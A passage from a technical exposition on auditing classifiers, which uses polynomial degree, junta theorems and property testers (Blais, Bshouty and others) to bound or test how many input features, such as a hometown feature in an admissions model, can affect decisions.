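For functions in general, the 1994 bound is the smallest of the three formulas up to degree 8, and the 4.394 formula is the smallest from degree 9. The 6.614 formula is smaller than the 1994 bound only from degree 14. In 2019, Wellens also calculated separate bounds for individual degrees. These equal the 1994 bound up to degree 7 and are slightly lower at degree 8, where the bound is 1,008. They are about 2,100 at degree 9 and 4,300 at degree 10.

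At degrees 1 and 2, the bound equals the number of features in the example, so it cannot be improved. At degree 3, these results narrow the true maximum to 10, 11 or 12.

### Limits from the other measures

A decision tree of depth D has at most 2^D − 1 nodes that read a feature, so at most that many features are relevant. Hans-Ulrich Simon proved in 1983 that a function of sensitivity s has at most s·4^s relevant features. Wellens's version of the argument resembles the one for degree. Every relevant feature has influence at least 4^(1−s), and the total influence equals the average sensitivity over all inputs, which is at most s. There are therefore at most s·4^(s−1) relevant features.

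The lower limit on influence can be sharper for a particular feature. If m is the largest sum of the two inputs' sensitivities in any of the feature's witness pairs, then its influence is at least 2^(2−m). R has only one witness pair. The rejected applicant in that pair has sensitivity 4, and the admitted one has sensitivity 2 because only flipping E or R would change the decision. The sum is 6, so the minimum influence is 2^(−4) = 1/16, which is again exactly R's influence.

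The next table shows these limits for the admissions classifier, where d is degree, D is depth, C is certificate complexity and s is sensitivity. The monotone limits apply after the change to how the college records first-time applicants.

| What the auditor knows | Limit on relevant features | Admissions classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | d·2^(d−1) | 80 |
| Depth | 2^D − 1 | 31 |
| Certificate complexity | 4^C / 2 | 128 |
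| Sensitivity | s·4^(s−1) | 256 |
| Degree and sensitivity | 8.277·2^(d/2 + s) | 749 |
| Degree, and that it is monotone | 1.325·2^d | 42 |
| Sensitivity, and that it is monotone | 4^s / 2 | 128 |
| Depth, and that it is monotone | 2^D / 4 + 2 | 10 |

Depth is the most useful measure here, especially with monotonicity, but the ranking differs for other rules. The scholarship rule has 9 relevant features. Its degree allows at most 2,249, its depth at most 511, and its certificate complexity of 3 at most 32.

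Wellens conjectures that the factor s in Simon's theorem is unnecessary, so that every function with sensitivity s would depend on at most a constant times 4^s features. The result for monotone functions and the combined limit from degree and sensitivity both support this. An auditor can seldom establish the sensitivity of a large model from queries, because sensitivity is a maximum over all inputs. Depth is easier because it can be read directly from a copy of the decision tree. Methods for finding certificates also use the model's internals.

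### What a count can certify

Suppose that admissions software receives 200 yes/no features, including R, and that its documentation shows that it uses a decision tree of depth 3. At most seven features can be relevant, so at least 193 never change a decision. If the auditor knows only that the degree is at most 3, at most 12 features can be relevant, so at least 188 are unused. In both cases the auditor has proved that most features are unused but doesn't know whether R is one of them.

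Counting can show that R is irrelevant only if the auditor finds as many other relevant features as the complexity bound allows. The depth-3 tree can have at most seven relevant features, so if the auditor finds witness pairs for seven features other than R, R cannot be relevant. Once the auditor has the pairs, confirming them takes at most 14 queries, none of which has to change R. But if the tree reads the same feature in two places, it has at most six relevant features, so the auditor will never find a seventh and cannot rule out R by counting.

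Most classifiers have far fewer relevant features than the bound allows. Without the hometown condition, the admissions classifier has degree 4 and four relevant features, E, F, G and W, while the bound for degree 4 is 32. After these four are proved relevant, the bound still allows 28 more. The classifier has only five inputs, so the bound excludes none of them. A count of relevant features is informative only when the classifier receives more features than the bound allows.

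Concluding that the classifier does not depend on R therefore usually requires evidence about R itself. Random testing can provide this evidence because, by the influence bound, a relevant feature of a low-degree function has enough witness pairs that random tests are likely to find one fairly soon.

The same limits can expose a false description of a model. If the auditor finds eight relevant features in software that the vendor describes as a yes/no decision tree of depth 3, the description is wrong. Thirteen relevant features would show that the degree is above 3, and 100 would show that it is at least 6, since degree 5 allows at most 80. Witness pairs are enough to prove these conclusions, so the auditor does not need to see the model.

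### Features with more than two values

Suppose the college records hometowns in five income bands instead of as rich or not rich. The hometown feature is relevant if two inputs that differ only in the band receive different decisions. The classifier's polynomial may need powers of this feature up to the fourth, and its ordinary degree then depends on which numbers the college assigns to the bands. Potapov (2024), in *On the number of relevant variables for discrete functions*, shows that the degree does not depend on those numbers if it is defined as the largest number of different features in any term. By this definition, the term 5·x·y²·z³ has degree 3 because it contains three features.

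Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, gives an equivalent definition without polynomials. The degree is the smallest number t such that the function is a sum of functions that each depend on at most t features. The paper proves that a yes/no function of degree d whose features each have q values, with q at least 3, has at most m·q^d relevant features, where

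m = 2q(q² + 4q + 1)/(q − 1)^4.

For q from 3 to 7, it improves the constant m to 2.854, 1.749, 1.263, 0.994 and 0.814, respectively. The proof adapts the weights used by Chiarelli and colleagues. Trees that branch q ways and read a new feature at every node have (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) relevant features, so q^d is the right rate of growth.

Valyuzhenich (2024), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables for Boolean functions*, used an argument much like Nisan and Szegedy's to prove an earlier bound of d·q^(d+1)/(4(q − 1)), which is smaller at low degrees. The next table compares the two bounds at degree 3.

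| Values per feature | 2024 bound | 2026 bound | Branching-tree example | 2026 bound is smaller from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 77 | 13 | degree 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 111 | 21 | degree 6 |
| 5 | 117 | 157 | 31 | degree 5 |
| 6 | 194 | 214 | 43 | degree 4 |
| 7 | 300 | 279 | 57 | degree 3 |

Potapov adds bounds that also account for how rapidly the decision varies as a feature's value changes. These bounds are slightly smaller for some functions.

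A classifier of degree 3 can depend on at most 12 yes/no features. With five-valued features the limit rises to 117, so a degree bound is much less informative when features take many values. But at degree 1, at most one feature is relevant, however many values the features take.

The lower limit on influence also weakens. If two income bands ever lead to different decisions, they do so for at least a fraction q^(1−d) of the settings of the other features, by the argument with the largest term. At degree 3 this is 1/25 for five-valued features, compared with 1/4 for yes/no features.

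A decision can also have more than two outcomes, as when a college admits, rejects or waitlists an applicant. Potapov proves that a function with three possible outputs has at most d·q^(d+1)/(3(q − 1)) relevant features, which is a third more than the 2024 bound for yes/no decisions.

The degree of a numerical score does not limit how many relevant features it can have. A score that adds one point for every favourable fact has degree 1, and every fact is relevant, however many there are. The proof's step about total influence fails for scores because it requires the squared output to always be 1. The lower limit on each feature's influence still holds because it uses only the polynomial, so a relevant feature of a degree-d score changes the score in at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of pairs.

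Auditors should also check which kind of polynomial a stated degree refers to. Cryptographers often write Boolean functions as polynomials in which 1 + 1 = 0. In this form, parity, which returns 1 when an odd number of features equal 1, is the sum of its features and has degree 1 however many features there are. Potapov uses parity to show that this kind of degree does not limit the number of relevant features. As an ordinary polynomial, parity on n features has degree n.

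### One-hot features

One-hot coding represents a month as twelve yes/no features, exactly one of which equals 1. The college could code its five income bands the same way, as a block of five features. The bounds for yes/no features do not apply inside such a block, because they rely on every combination of zeros and ones being possible.

On a one-hot block, every function has degree 1. Suppose a rule accepts applications sent in a month with 31 days. The sum of the features for those seven months is 1 if the application was sent in one of them and 0 otherwise, so it equals the rule's output. Any other set of months works the same way. A bound for degree 1 would allow only one relevant feature, but no single month's feature determines this decision.

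The polynomial is no longer unique either. Since the twelve features always add up to 1, the rule can also be written as 1 minus the sum of the features for the other five months. Filmus and Ihringer (2018) point out in *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* that a function on such inputs does not have a unique set of features it depends on. Here, either the features for the seven long months or those for the five short months are enough to determine the decision.

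Filmus and Ihringer study the more general case of inputs with exactly k ones among n features. If k and n − k are both large enough relative to the degree, the maximum number of relevant features is the same as for unrestricted inputs. Filmus (2022), in *Junta threshold for low degree Boolean functions on the slice*, showed that when at most half of the features equal 1, degree d limits the number of relevant features if and only if k is at least 2d. A one-hot block has k = 1, which is below this threshold for every d ≥ 1.

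If a college's application form requires applicants to choose exactly two courses, then k = 2. When there are at least four courses, an admission decision of degree 1 depends on at most one of them. At degree 2, there is no limit on how many courses the decision can depend on. For example, the college could divide a long list of courses into pairs and admit anyone who chose both courses in a pair. This rule is the sum of the products of the two features in each pair, which is a polynomial of degree 2 that involves every course.

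The solution for one-hot blocks is to count each block as a single feature with several values. Suppose a classifier receives many such blocks, such as one for the month and one for the income band. The product of two features from the same block is always 0, so a term needs at most one feature from each block. A polynomial of degree t is then a sum of functions that each depend on at most t blocks, which is Valyuzhenich's definition of degree for features with several values. The bounds in the last table therefore limit the number of relevant blocks, with q set to the size of the largest block.

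## Certifying that one feature is unused when the degree is low

Counting relevant features rarely shows whether R is one of them, but a bound on the degree can help. In a classifier of degree at most d, every relevant feature changes the decision in at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. With such a bound, an auditor can flip R on a limited number of inputs and, if no decision changes, conclude that the classifier does not use R.

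### Obtaining a degree bound

The bound on the degree usually comes from the model's structure. Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a product with one factor for each feature on the path to it. The factor is x if feature x must be 1 to reach the leaf, and 1 − x if it must be 0. The tree's polynomial is the sum of these products over all the leaves labeled yes, so a tree of depth d has degree at most d. *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (2025) gives the same bound for any deterministic procedure that reads features one at a time, including nested if-statements.

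A k-junta has degree at most k, so an auditor who knows how many features a model uses, but not which ones, can still bound its degree. For example, Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* that every decision tree or Boolean formula of size k is a k-junta. For trees, depth usually gives a better bound on the degree.

An auditor who can read the tree can check whether R appears in it. The tests in this section apply when the owner reveals the depth but keeps the tree confidential, perhaps by showing only the setting that limited the depth during training.

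The degree bound must also hold when the classifier is written in terms of the features that the auditor flips. Suppose a tree tests whether at least one of ten hardship criteria is met, and the auditor's features are the ten separate criteria. That single test has degree 10 in the auditor's features, so the depth of the tree no longer bounds the degree.

### Votes over many trees

Many classifiers combine the votes of a large number of shallow trees. If 100 trees of depth 3 each vote 0 or 1, the total is a sum of 100 polynomials of degree at most 3, so it also has degree at most 3. But the classifier then compares this total with a threshold, which can raise the degree far above 3.

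Suppose three trees read one feature each, x, y and z, and vote yes if it equals 1. The number of yes votes is x + y + z, which has degree 1. The majority decision is

xy + xz + yz − 2xyz,

which has degree 3. The same thing happens with more trees. If n trees each read a different feature and the classifier says yes when at least m of them vote yes, the coefficient of the term with all n features is, apart from its sign, the number of ways to choose m − 1 items from n − 1. This is never zero, so the decision has degree n although every tree has degree 1.

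An auditor who mistakenly assumed degree 1 would test only one pair of inputs, since changing a relevant feature of a degree-1 classifier always changes the decision. In a majority vote of 101 one-feature trees, changing a feature changes the decision only when the other 100 votes are tied, which happens in about 8 per cent of random pairs. The auditor would therefore miss the feature about 92 per cent of the time.

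The degree of the combined decision can still be bounded. Running 100 trees of depth 3 one after another reads at most 300 features, so the degree is at most 300, but this bound is much too high to be useful. For three trees of depth 2, the bound is 6, and the random test described below needs 146 pairs for a 1 per cent error probability.

A better solution is to ask the owner for the number of votes as well as the decision. If the trees have depth 3, the number of votes has degree at most 3, so any feature that affects it does so in at least a quarter of pairs, regardless of the number of trees. If R never changes the number of votes, it cannot change the decision at any threshold. The same method works for models that add up their trees' numerical outputs, if the owner returns the total without rounding. However, a change in the total does not prove that R ever changes a decision.

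### What queries can show about the degree

If the owner provides no structural information, an auditor can test the degree with queries. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017) describe such a test in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*. The number of queries depends on d but not on the number of features. The auditor repeatedly picks two features at random and sets them to be always equal or always opposite. Once only k independent features remain, where k depends on d, the auditor queries all 2^k inputs and calculates the degree of the resulting function.

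Tying features together never raises the degree, so if the function that results has degree above d, the classifier does too. If the classifier is ε-far from every function of degree at most d, each run has some minimum chance of revealing this, and the auditor can repeat the test to increase the overall chance.

The first test for this problem needed about 64^d/ε² queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and later tests need fewer. The test in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) needs about 4^d + 2^d/ε and can measure distance over any distribution of inputs, even one the auditor does not know. The test in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) needs about 4^d + 1/ε.

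Lower bounds are much smaller. *Lower Bounds on Testing Functions of Low Fourier Degree* (2012) reports that any test needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. *Distance-Sensitive Property Testing Lower Bounds* (2013) raises this to min(d, n − d)/√ε when ε is at least 2^(−d−1), even for tests that only have to reject classifiers that are ε-far from degree d + 1.

Similar tests exist for other kinds of input. *Low-Degree Testing Over Grids* (Amireddy, Srinivasan and Sudan, 2023) covers features with several values, where degree is the largest number of different features in a term. *Low-Degree Testing Over Boolean Slices* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) covers inputs with a fixed number of ones, such as forms on which every applicant must choose exactly k courses. The test for these inputs works when k is at least 4d and at most half the number of courses.

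None of these tests can establish the degree bound that an exact claim about R requires, because a classifier that passes may only be close to a low-degree function. The admissions classifier, for example, is close to its degree-4 companion.

Passing a degree test still supports an approximate claim. If a classifier is ε-close to a function that ignores R, the influence of R is at most 2ε. But an auditor can establish the same limit without testing the degree, by checking that the output stays the same across about ln(1/δ)/(2ε) random pairs of inputs that differ only in R. Here ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the accepted probability of error. Degree tests are therefore better for refuting a claimed bound than for confirming it.

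### The random flip test

The auditor gives every feature except R a random value, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and queries the classifier with R = 0 and again with R = 1. If the decisions differ, R is relevant and the test ends. Otherwise the auditor repeats the step with new random values.

If R is relevant and the degree is at most d, the chance that a random pair shows no change is at most 1 − 2^(1−d). The chance that m pairs all show no change is therefore at most (1 − 2^(1−d))^m, which is no more than δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)·2^(d−1). This formula slightly overstates the number of pairs needed. For δ = 0.01 and d = 3, it gives 19, but 17 are enough.

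The table compares this test with the exact test described in the next subsection.

| Degree bound d | Minimum influence of a relevant feature | Random test, δ = 0.01 | Exact test, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 17 pairs | 4,951 pairs |
| 5 | 1/16 | 72 pairs | 3,926,176 pairs |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 2,360 pairs | about 1.9 trillion pairs |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | about 2.4 million pairs | about 1.4 × 10^20 pairs |

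The number of queries the random test needs doubles each time the degree rises by one, but does not depend on the number of features. The test is practical at degree 10, and possible at degree 20 if the owner allows millions of queries. Lowering the error probability takes few extra queries. At degree 3, 49 pairs reduce it to one in a million.

The error probability δ is the chance that the test misses R if R is relevant. The probability that R is relevant after the classifier has passed is different, because it also depends on how likely R was to be relevant before the test.

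### The exact flip test

An auditor can eliminate the remaining chance of error by checking every pair in which at most d − 1 of the other features equal 1.

Suppose the college replaces its classifier with the rule F·G + (1−F)·W, which uses GPA for first-time applicants and work experience for everybody else. The auditor knows only that the classifier receives the five features E, F, G, W and R and has degree at most 2. Changing R from 0 to 1 changes the output by some polynomial A of degree at most 1, so

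A = a + b·E + c·F + g·G + w·W

for some unknown numbers a, b, c, g and w.

When the other features are all 0, flipping R changes the output by a, so if the decision stays the same, a must be 0. When only E is 1, the change is a + b, so if the decision stays the same, b is also 0. Three more pairs, in which only F, only G or only W is 1, show in the same way that c, g and w are 0. A is then zero everywhere, so checking five of the 16 pairs is enough to prove that R is not relevant.

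At higher degrees, A can also contain products of features. For each k from 2 to d − 1, pairs with k ones determine the coefficients of products of k features. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2024) uses the same link between a polynomial's coefficients and its values on inputs with few ones.

With 100 features and degree at most 3, the auditor checks one pair in which the other 99 features are all 0, 99 pairs in which exactly one of them is 1, and 4,851 pairs in which exactly two are 1. These 4,951 pairs take 9,902 queries, whereas a complete check would take 2^99 pairs. At degree 5 the auditor must check almost four million pairs, so the exact test is practical only at low degrees.

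The auditor can build the pairs from any starting applicant, not only one whose features are all 0, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a feature leaves the degree unchanged. As before, the auditor changes at most d − 1 features other than R. Starting from a typical applicant keeps most of the invented applicants fairly realistic.

The auditor can audit all 100 features exactly by querying every input with at most three ones. This takes 166,751 queries, compared with 990,200 for 100 separate tests, and determines the classifier's entire polynomial.

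### Unequal frequencies and multiple features

The random test needs more pairs if some feature values are rare. Suppose the auditor draws the features independently, and each feature takes each of its two values with probability at least λ. The proof of the influence bound shows that some setting of at most d − 1 features makes R matter, whatever values the other features take. That setting has probability at least λ^(d−1), so the minimum influence falls from 2^(1−d) to λ^(d−1).

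If λ is 0.1, the test needs 459 pairs at degree 3 instead of 17, and about 46,000 at degree 5 instead of 72. The solution is to invent applicants, making each feature's values equally likely whatever their frequencies among real ones. The test remains valid because whether R is relevant does not depend on the distribution of applicants.

Flipping R on real records is riskier, since real features are not independent and the records may include nobody for whom R matters.

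Auditing several features increases the chance of missing at least one that is relevant. Suppose the auditor tests all 200 features of a degree-3 classifier and wants a total error probability of at most 1 per cent. The standard correction divides this 1 per cent by 200, so each test is allowed an error probability of 0.005 per cent and needs 35 pairs.

The degree bound allows a smaller correction. Only relevant features can cause a false negative, and at degree 3 there are at most 12 of them, so dividing by 12 is enough. This reduces the number of pairs to 25 per feature, whether there are 200 features or 2,000. The auditor can also use the same 25 random applicants for every feature. Each applicant then requires one query for the original input and one for each flipped feature, or 5,025 queries in total for 200 features.

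### Classifiers that are only close to low degree

Some classifiers have a high degree but depend mainly on a few features. Two theorems describe when this happens.

A classifier's total influence is the sum of the influences of all its features. Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) shows that if the total influence is at most A, then for every ε the classifier is ε-close to a junta whose number of features depends only on A and ε. *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas* (Kindler and Safra, 2004) gives this number as 9^(A/ε). The admissions classifier has a total influence of 19/16, so for ε = 0.05 the limit is about 5 × 10^22 features, although a single feature, E, is enough.

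Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022), in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler*, show that the exponential growth of the limit is unavoidable. They also prove a version of the theorem with a weaker condition, which replaces total influence (the average sensitivity over all inputs) with the average of the sensitivity raised to a power p, for any fixed p between 1/2 and 1. The theorem fails at p = 1/2, because a majority vote over all features has a bounded average square root of sensitivity but is far from every small junta.

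The Kindler–Safra theorem applies when some polynomial of degree d, whose values need not be 0 or 1, approximates the classifier with an average squared error of at most ε. As stated by Dinur and colleagues, the theorem guarantees a yes/no function of degree at most d that disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction Cε of the inputs, where the constant C depends only on d. By Wellens's bound, this function has at most 4.394·2^d relevant features.

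Neither theorem can show that R is unused, because the nearby junta may ignore R while the classifier uses it on the few inputs where the two disagree. For example, a larger version of the admissions classifier, with 29 alternative conditions in the bracket instead of four, admits applicants who passed the exam and meet at least one condition, one of which is a rich hometown. It disagrees with the one-feature rule "admit everyone who passed" on a single input out of about a billion, and its total influence is about 1.00000005. It easily meets the requirements of both theorems, but its degree is 30 and R is relevant.

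R may also matter much more for real applicants than for uniformly random ones. Suppose only 1 per cent of applicants meet each condition, independently of the others. About 75 per cent of those who passed the exam then meet none of the other 28 conditions, so R decides their outcome. With uniform inputs, R matters in only one pair in 537 million. Kindler and Safra warn that a function close to a junta under one set of feature frequencies may be far from every junta under another.

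Dinur and colleagues show how the theorem changes when each feature equals 1 with a small probability p. Even a classifier that is ε-close to degree 1 may then resemble an "or" of up to about √ε/p features, ignoring a constant factor. For ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, that is about 100 features.

### When the degree bound is wrong

The most serious failure is a degree bound that is too low, because both flip tests can then certify as unused a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the college's documents state that the admissions classifier has degree 2, when its degree is 5. The exact test would check the five pairs in which at most one of E, F, G and W equals 1. The only witness pair for R has both E and F equal to 1, so the auditor would find no change and wrongly certify R as unused. The random test would use seven pairs and miss R with 64 per cent probability.

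If the auditor aims for a 1 per cent error probability but the degree bound is one below the true degree, the probability of missing a relevant feature can rise to about 10 per cent. It can reach 32 per cent if the bound is two too low, and 56 per cent if it is three too low.

A bound can be wrong even if the owner is honest. The documentation may describe a tree accurately but leave out a rule that overrides it for certain applicants, or a step that calculates the tree's inputs from other features. The owner may also have replaced the model since writing the documentation.

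Finding too many relevant features, or one with too little influence, would expose a claimed degree that is too low. Suppose the documents claim degree 3, and the auditor has a witness pair showing that work experience (W) is relevant. At degree 3, flipping W should change the decision in at least a quarter of random pairs, or about 50 out of 200. In the admissions classifier, it would change only 12 or 13.

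The share of inputs that a classifier accepts can also rule out a low degree. Bshouty and Haddad note that when the features and decisions take the values −1 and 1, all coefficients of a function of degree d are multiples of 1/2^(d−1). The share of accepted inputs must therefore be a multiple of 1/2^d. At degree 3, it could be 37.5 or 50 per cent but nothing in between. The admissions classifier accepts 15 of 32 inputs, or about 46.9 per cent. Querying 10,000 uniformly random applicants would estimate this share to within about 1.3 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, which is accurate enough to reject degree 3.

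A more thorough check is to calculate the whole polynomial from the inputs with at most d ones and compare its values with the classifier's decisions on other inputs. If the admissions classifier had degree 2, its decisions on the 16 inputs with at most two ones would imply the polynomial E − E·F, which admits only applicants who passed the exam and have applied before. But the classifier admits Susan, a first-time applicant with a high GPA, which is enough to prove that its degree is above 2. An auditor could use the previous year's applications for this comparison.

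The calculated polynomial may also take values other than 0 and 1, which would prove that the bound is wrong. Bshouty and Haddad show that if this happens on any input, it happens on at least a fraction 4^(−d) of them. At degree 3 this is 1 in 64, so evaluating the polynomial on 293 random inputs would find such a value, if one exists, with at least 99 per cent probability, without querying the classifier again.

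These checks can expose a false degree bound, but passing them does not prove that the bound holds. The larger admissions classifier, with its 29 conditions, would almost certainly pass any check based on random inputs, even a check for degree 1. A dishonest owner who knew which pairs the exact test would use could also write software that ignores R only on those pairs. Choosing the starting applicant at random and keeping it secret makes this harder. The auditor still needs evidence that the bound applies to the software that makes the real decisions, including every step before and after the tree.

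## Testing from queries or data whether only a few features matter

The flip tests require a degree bound, which many owners cannot supply. Without one, an auditor can still use queries to test whether a classifier with hundreds of features relies on only a few of them, if an approximate answer is acceptable. Computer scientists call this kind of problem property testing.

A tester for k-juntas is a randomised procedure that takes a number k and a tolerance ε. It must accept every k-junta with probability at least 2/3, and reject every classifier that is ε-far from all k-juntas with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject classifiers in between, which have more than k relevant features but agree with some k-junta on nearly all inputs.

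The admissions classifier is an in-between case at ε = 0.05, because it differs from a one-feature rule on only about 3.1 per cent of inputs. A tester may therefore accept or reject it for any k from 1 to 4. At ε = 0.03, a tester must reject it with probability at least 2/3 for each of these values of k.

The success probability of 2/3 is a convention, because an auditor can raise it by running the tester several times. Some testers have one-sided error, meaning that they always accept k-juntas, so a rejection proves that more than k features are relevant. If a classifier is ε-far from every k-junta, the probability that five independent runs of such a tester all accept it is at most (1/3)^5, or about 0.4 per cent.

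### Redrawing a named set of features

An auditor who already knows which features to ask about can also use the basic step of these testers by itself. To test G, W and R, for example, the auditor draws a random applicant and queries the classifier, then gives these three features new random values, keeps E and F unchanged, and queries again. If the decisions differ, at least one of the three features is relevant.

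The survey *Testing Juntas* (Blais, 2010) calls this the Independence Test. The redraw rate of the set is the probability that the decision changes. For G, W and R in the admissions classifier, a change requires E = F = 1, which has probability 1/4. It also requires exactly one of the two draws to have G = W = R = 0, which has probability 2 · 1/8 · 7/8 = 7/32. The redraw rate is therefore 7/128, or about 5.5 per cent.

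Redrawing a single feature leaves its value unchanged half the time, so the redraw rate is half the influence, and flipping the feature is twice as efficient. Redrawing is better for larger sets, because flipping every feature at once can leave the decision unchanged even if the set matters.

If the redraw rate is q, the classifier's distance to the nearest function that ignores the set is between q/2 and q.

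Substituting one fixed list of values for the set into every input gives a function that ignores the set. Averaged over all possible lists, this function disagrees with the classifier on a share q of inputs, so at least one list gives a disagreement of q or less. The smallest possible disagreement is therefore at most q. For the lower limit, take any function that ignores the set and disagrees with the classifier on a share d of inputs. It gives the same answer before and after a redraw, so the classifier's decision can change only if the two functions disagree on at least one of the two inputs. Each disagreement has probability d, so q is at most 2d.

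If the redraw rate is at least 5 per cent, the chance that 90 random pairs all agree is less than 1 per cent. This is true whether the set has three features or 300, so 180 queries are enough to test a long list of features together.

The same approach works for real applicants, even if their distribution is unknown. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) uses a lemma about keeping some features of a real record and replacing the rest with uniformly random values. If the classifier is ε-far, over the real population, from every function that ignores the replaced features, the replacement changes the decision with probability at least ε.

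### Blais's adaptive tester

An auditor who doesn't know which features matter could test each one separately, but the number of queries would then grow with n. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, avoids this by testing groups of features. The tester works as follows:

1. Split the features at random into groups.
2. Draw a random input. Make a second input by redrawing every feature, except those in groups that the tester has already found. Query both.
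3. If the decisions differ, use binary search to find one group that contains a relevant feature, and add it to the list of found groups.
4. Reject as soon as the list contains more than k groups. If this has not happened after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds of steps 2 and 3, accept.

For the binary search, the auditor builds a hybrid input that takes the second input's values in half of the groups where the two inputs differ, and the first input's values everywhere else. The classifier's decision on the hybrid must differ from its decision on one of the two original inputs. The auditor keeps that input and the hybrid, which differ in only about half as many groups, and repeats the step until the two inputs differ in a single group. With s groups, the search takes at most log₂ s queries, rounded up.

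The groups on the list do not overlap and each contains a relevant feature, so if there are k + 1 groups, at least k + 1 features are relevant. The tester therefore never rejects a k-junta.

### A run by hand

Suppose the college claims that its new rule, F·G + (1−F)·W, uses at most two features. The rule uses three, and every function of two features disagrees with it on at least a quarter of inputs. The auditor, who does not know the rule, sets k = 2 and happens to draw the groups {E, R}, {F}, {G} and {W}. The table lists the values of E, F, G, W and R in that order.

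| Round | First input | Decision | Second input | Decision | Group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 | Yes | 0 0 0 0 1 | No | {F} |
| 2 | 0 1 0 1 0 | No | 1 1 0 0 1 | No | None |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 | No | 1 1 1 0 0 | Yes | {G} |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 0 | Yes | 1 0 1 0 0 | No | {W} |

In round 1 the inputs differ in the groups {E, R}, {F} and {G}. The auditor first takes E, R and F from the second input, which gives 0 0 1 0 1 and the decision no. The auditor then takes only E and R from the second input, which gives 0 1 1 0 1 and the decision yes. These two hybrids differ only in F, so they are a witness pair for F.

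From round 2 onwards, the auditor holds F fixed within each round. It finds nothing in round 2. In round 3, two more hybrids lead to {G}, which the auditor then also holds fixed. In round 4, one hybrid leads to {W}. The list now contains three groups, so the tester rejects. The run takes 13 queries and produces three witness pairs.

The original admissions classifier takes longer, because four of its features rarely matter. Suppose an auditor is testing a claim that the classifier uses at most four features, with each feature as its own group, and has already found E. The other four features together have a redraw rate of 15/256, which falls to 1/32 when only one is left to find. The auditor needs about 89 more rounds on average to find all four.

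### Why the tester works

If a classifier is ε-far from every k-junta, then for any k features, the redraw rate of the remaining features is at least ε. Otherwise, fixing the remaining features at some values would produce a k-junta less than ε away from the classifier. A tester that has found at most k features therefore has at least an ε chance of finding another in each round.

Groups complicate this argument, because k groups can contain far more than k features. Lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 522* explain that the groups help only if each contains at most one relevant feature. Blais proves that if the features are split randomly into enough groups, then with probability at least 5/6, the redraw rate of the features outside any k groups is still at least ε/2.

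The proof uses the classifier's polynomial, with features and decisions coded as −1 and 1. A term with more than 2k features is very likely to have features in more than k groups, so no k groups contain all of it. Only a limited number of features can have much influence through the smaller terms, and a fine split puts each of these in a different group. The remaining features have so little influence that their combined influence in any group is small.

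With a redraw rate of at least ε/2, finding k + 1 groups takes at most 2(k + 1)/ε rounds on average. The tester allows six times as many, so it runs out of rounds with probability at most 1/6. Adding the 1/6 chance of a bad split keeps the total error within the permitted 1/3. The total number of queries grows as k log k + k/ε and does not depend on n. Blais notes in a survey that learning a k-junta and then checking it on random inputs takes about k log n/ε queries.

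The proof uses 10^20 · k^9/ε^5 groups, or about 6 × 10^32 for k = 5 and ε = 0.05. Real classifiers have far fewer features, so an auditor can make each feature its own group. Each search then ends in a witness pair and identifies the feature. With 100 features, a search takes at most seven queries. If a classifier is 0.05-far from every 5-junta, 260 rounds will detect this with at least 99 per cent probability, using at most 562 queries.

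Blais's tester also works when features and decisions have more than two values, and when some feature values are drawn more often than others, provided the features are drawn independently. A month can therefore be a single feature with twelve values. Real-valued inputs need other testers.

Little improvement is possible when ε is fixed because, as Bshouty reports, Sağlam proved that every adaptive tester needs a number of queries at least proportional to k log k. When ε is very small, the term k/ε dominates the query count, and the tester of Bshouty and Haddad needs on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries instead. For k = 5 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, this reduces the count from about 5,000 to 1,160. For k = 20, it reduces the count only if ε is below about one in a million.

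### Queries fixed in advance

Blais's tester is adaptive because each search depends on earlier answers. If an owner agrees to process only a single batch of invented applicants, the auditor has to choose every query beforehand.

A simple design splits the features into about k² groups, redraws the values in each group separately many times, and accepts if redrawing changes a decision for at most k groups. It takes about k⁴/ε queries, according to Blais's survey. Blais's *Improved Bounds for Testing Juntas* gives a design that takes about k^(3/2)/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which disproved a conjecture that k²/ε was the best possible. Later work showed that no fixed design can do much better than k^(3/2)/ε.

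### Measuring error over real applicants

So far, ε has been a share of uniformly random inputs, but a college may care more about its own applicants. In distribution-free testing, ε is a share of an unknown population, such as those applicants. The auditor can draw records from that population and also query the classifier on invented inputs.

Bshouty's tester splits the features into 2k² random groups. It takes a real record, sets every feature outside the groups found so far to 0, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the tester uses binary search to find a new group, and it rejects if it finds more than k groups. The search ends after 2·ln(15k)/ε records in a row leave the decision unchanged, which is 173 records for k = 5 and ε = 0.05. The tester then checks that each group behaves like a single feature. Finally, it redraws the features in the found groups, except for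 the one in each group that appears to matter, and rejects if a decision changes.

The tester makes about (k/ε)·log(k/ε) queries in total. It has two-sided error, since it can reject a k-junta if two relevant features fall in the same group. For k = 5, the chance of this is at most 20 per cent. A rejection therefore proves that the classifier is not a k-junta only if the tester has found more than k groups. The earlier tester that Bshouty improves on has one-sided error but needs about k²/ε queries.

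A tester that fixes its queries in advance needs many more of them here than with uniform inputs. Bshouty reports that it needs at least about 2^(k/3) queries, and that the best known method uses about 2^k/ε.

### Working from records alone

An auditor without query access has only past records. The algorithm that Beretta and colleagues analyse, which discards any set of k features on which two records match but have different decisions, rejects the claim if no set survives. They prove that the number of records it needs grows as

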